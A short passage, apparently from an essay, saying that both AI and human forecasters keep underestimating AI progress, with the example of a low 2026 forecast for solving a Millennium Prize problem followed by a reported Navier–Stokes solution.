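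AI forecasters also seem to make the usual error of underestimating AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both done so every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An expert who predicted slow progress in mathematics and checked with an AI forecaster that summer would have gotten a similar forecast.
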